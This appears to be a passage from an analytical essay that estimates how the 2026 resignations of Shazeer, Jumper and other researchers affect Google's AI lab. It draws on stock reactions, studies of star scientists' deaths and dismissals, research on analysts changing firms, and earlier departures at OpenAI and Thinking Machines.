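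*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news. Shazeer announced his move on Wednesday 17 June, and investors had all of Thursday to react. But by ValueRay's figures the shares ended that short week up 2.87%, so a large fall on Thursday is unlikely. Jumper posted on the Friday holiday, so investors could first trade on his news on Monday. Applied strictly, the method attributes nearly all of Monday's loss to Jumper's departure and almost none to Shazeer's, even though Shazeer had been helping to lead Gemini.

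After the second resignation, investors probably saw a pattern and began to worry about who would leave next and what the departing researchers knew about Gemini's prospects. Those worries would explain the size of the loss better than the value of the two men themselves. If the index fell by 1%, the abnormal loss was more than 60 times the reported $2.7 billion cost of the deal that brought Shazeer back.

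### The shares before and after

Alphabet's shares fell again on Tuesday, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026). On Thursday they lost their gains after CNBC reported that more researchers were planning to leave for rivals, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Hit By Another Wave Of AI Departures* (2026).

The shares recovered fairly quickly, reaching $361.21 in early July, about 2% below their price before the fall, according to Stock Unlock. By about September the price was near $340, according to Google. Alphabet had other news in those months, including the delayed flagship model and a change of leadership at the lab, so the later decline is weak evidence about the effect of the two resignations in June.

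Alphabet's shares had also been falling before anyone resigned. *Alphabet Shares Slide 6% After Top AI Researchers Depart for Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Monday's close was 14.4% below the mid-May peak. The shares were already about 10% below that peak the week before, so roughly two-thirds of the decline had happened by then. The Motley Fool reports that they had been trading at an unusual premium. Investors who pay a high price for a company's prospects tend to be nervous about bad news.

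Reed Albergotti of Semafor wrote that such departures are "often bigger PR headaches than operational ones" and that a handful of them across Google's huge AI effort did not justify a big fall in its shares. Albergotti offered no data, but economists have studied a similar question for years by tracking scientists who suddenly lost a colleague.

### What happens when a colleague dies

Comparing a lab's work before and after a researcher resigns can overstate the harm done by the departure, because researchers choose when to leave. They often know before outsiders do that a project is in trouble, and if they leave early, the decline that follows looks like a result of their leaving. Gemini was already slipping in the rankings before June, so a simple comparison would be misleading in this case.

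A sudden death is different because it has nothing to do with how well the work is going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) used sudden deaths to study American life scientists. They started with 10,349 eminent researchers, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes, and found 112 who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active. They followed these scientists' coauthors at US medical schools, a total of 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor.

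Each collaborator had a match of similar career age and publishing record whose own star coauthor had not died. The effect of a death is then:

effect = (change in output of the dead star's collaborators) − (change in output of their matches)

Subtracting the second change removes whatever would have happened anyway, such as people slowing down as they age. Azoulay and colleagues found that collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. The average star had 47 coauthors, so if they were equally productive, a star's death reduced their combined output by as much as losing two to four of them would, in addition to the loss of the star's own research.

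The decline was steepest among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's. It was not significantly steeper for recent or frequent collaborators, or for those whose star was well connected at the main funding agency. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the surviving coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

Universities are a poor match for Google, though, because each professor runs a separate laboratory. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) studies people whose work is closer to a company researcher's. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell linked US patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 similar people whose co-inventor lived.

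Eight years after a co-inventor's death, the surviving inventors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. Most of the lost patents were ones they would have made with the person who died. Inventors who had worked with that person for longer lost more, which suggests that two inventors gradually learn how to work with each other and have to start again with somebody new.

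Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had the same employer as the person who died but had never shared a patent with that person. These coworkers were slightly more likely to be employed and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because the death freed up promotions and resources. The harm was limited to the small group who had shared patents with the inventor who died.

In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) followed the collaborators of 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly. Overall, the collaborators became moderately less productive, but those at the dead inventor's own company showed no decline. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think the company had to fill the gap quickly, which put the remaining team in a good position to ask for more resources and better conditions.

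A leader's absence may even help newcomers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died at the peak of their careers. Outsiders entered those fields after the deaths, and their work was disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Apparently they had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Something similar could happen inside a company if a famous researcher's favourite approach has been taking up money and computing power.

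### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Because it chose them for their ancestry or politics, the dismissals, like deaths, can help economists study the causal effects of losing scientists. Some departments lost many people while others lost none.

Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2011) covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who remained were no less productive after losing colleagues from their own department, even very good ones. However, according to Jaravel and colleagues, Waldinger found in related work that losing an average coauthor cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

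The universities themselves did worse than the people who stayed. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10% of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their abilities, lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments usually differ. Output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital to bombs lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded.

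These findings are consistent with each other. Losing its best scientists can permanently weaken a department even if everyone left behind works as well as before, because it no longer has the leavers' own research and may not be able to hire people as good. Some of the dismissed scientists went on to work abroad, so their dismissals are a little more like moves to a competitor than deaths are.

It still involved far heavier losses than Google's. A tenth of DeepMind would be about 600 people, and even thirteen exceptional researchers are unlikely to account for that much of its ability. The comparison with bombing is also weak, because a physicist in the 1930s could do a good deal of work in a damaged building, while an AI researcher can do very little without chips.

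### Stars who changed firms

Shazeer and Jumper chose to leave, as do most financial analysts who change jobs. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The researchers could measure performance before and after a move because the magazine Institutional Investor ranks analysts every year by asking the fund managers who use their research.

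Analysts who changed banks did about 20% worse on average and had not recovered five years later. One who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. The hiring bank's shares fell by an average of 0.74% when it announced that it had hired a star analyst, which suggests that investors expected trouble.

These results are about what a rival gains, which matters as much to Google as its own loss. If a star's success depends partly on the old employer's tools and colleagues, the new employer doesn't get all of it. But Groysberg, Lee and Nanda's *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) reports that analysts who joined a firm with equal capabilities did worse for only two years. Those who brought teammates, or joined a stronger firm, showed no significant decline.

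OpenAI's AI resources are comparable to Google's, so Shazeer's move most resembles the analysts' moves that were followed by a two-year dip in performance. Two years would be a long time in a field where a flagship model can go out of date in months. Jumper's move to Anthropic is more like a team moving together, because two AlphaFold colleagues also went. The comparison with analysts is loose, because an analyst who changes banks usually covers the same industry for the same clients, while a researcher may start on a different problem.

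The most relevant study of the colleagues left behind is Do and Zhang's *Peer Effects Among Financial Analysts*, which used 279,899 yearly records of analysts' forecasts for particular companies from 1994 to 2017. The other analysts' forecasts became 5.6% more accurate when a star analyst arrived, but the effects of a star leaving were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Do and Zhang suggest that colleagues keep much of what a star has taught them.

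A colleague's odds of becoming a star were 32% lower if the departing star covered the same industry than if the star covered a different one. Losing a well-established star also did more harm than losing a newer one. For Google, this suggests looking for damage in Gemini's technical teams and among leaders such as Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

These analysts left by choice, so whatever made them leave could also have affected their colleagues, a problem that studying deaths avoids. Do and Zhang therefore looked for something that makes stars more likely to leave without otherwise affecting their colleagues. They chose the number of stars at a firm who were at the age when analysts often move and had former colleagues working elsewhere. Their conclusions held up. The method is weaker than using deaths, because a firm with many well-connected stars may differ from others in ways that also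 affect its analysts.

Do and Zhang disagree with Groysberg and colleagues about how a star's arrival affects the new team. Groysberg and colleagues wrote that it damages the team for years, through resentment over pay and resources. Do and Zhang's more positive result is more convincing because they used a larger sample and accounted for whether the firm was growing.

### From inventors and analysts to an AI lab

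These studies allow a rough estimate of the effect on DeepMind. Suppose each of the thirteen well-known people who left Google in 2026 had 47 close collaborators at the lab, the lifetime average for stars in the medical study. Suppose also that these groups did not overlap and that each collaborator eventually became 15% less productive. The lost output would equal that of 92 researchers, or about 1.5% of a lab of 6,000. A lab growing by 12% a year would add that many people in about seven weeks.

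This adds up the work of individuals, but a flagship model is a single product that hundreds of people build together, and a few leaders decide on its architecture, its training data and who gets the computing power. One bad decision can waste months of everyone's time. None of the studies measured the loss of a leader with that much influence over one project, and their averages would hide a few very damaging cases. But Google's neglect of coding began while all of its famous leaders were still there, so losing a leader doesn't always mean losing good judgement.

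Losing a researcher to a rival can also hurt an employer more than losing one to death, because the rival benefits. OpenAI gained whatever Google lost in Shazeer. Poege and colleagues point out that former collaborators often keep exchanging knowledge after one of them changes employer, which reduces the loss, but competing AI labs have good reason to prevent that. A researcher can still use general experience at the new lab, including a sense of which ideas are not worth trying.

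The German inventors were also less likely to leave after a colleague's death. At Google, one resignation seems to have encouraged others, so the total loss could be much larger than a study of deaths would suggest.

The losses in Jaravel and colleagues' study built up over eight years. Google returned to first place in October, four months after the June announcements, which is too soon to rule out a similar slow decline.

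### Precedents at other AI labs

Google has lost leading researchers before. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors. Seven had left Google by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the last, Llion Jones, left in 2023. Google fell behind in those years, but OpenAI had hired only one of the eight, Łukasz Kaiser. It could use the transformer without hiring the others because Google had published the idea. Google then caught up, taking first place with Gemini 3 in 2025, though only Shazeer had returned by then.

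OpenAI lost even more of its leadership in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. In September, chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph resigned on the same day. OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 that December, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Google overtook OpenAI in November 2025, but OpenAI had regained the lead by January 2026.

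Some of that work was well under way before the resignations, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1 about two weeks before Murati left. Even so, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, technology chief and research chief within five months and was still competing for first place more than a year later. Its experience is probably the best precedent for Google, because OpenAI was also a large lab with a popular product and plenty of computing power.

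The people who left found it harder to build a frontier model without those things. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. By January 2026 it had released one product, Tinker, a tool for adapting other organisations' open models (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had released no model, though he had said it might wait for a fundamental breakthrough.

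That month, Thinking Machines lost co-founders Zoph and Luke Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz to OpenAI. At least two more researchers were leaving, and another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta. Kahn and Goldman thought such start-ups were struggling to match the big labs on pay and computing power.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI may have seen a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising, since venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave. Albergotti's distinction between publicity and operations doesn't hold for a company like Thinking Machines, which needs investors' confidence to pay for its next round of research. Google is much safer because it has large profits of its own, but it had raised $141 billion since October, so it still has reason to care what investors think.

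The most damaging departures from any AI lab may have been those of the OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic. OpenAI showed no obvious harm at first and released ChatGPT the year after Anthropic was founded. But by June 2026, Anthropic's best model ranked above OpenAI's.
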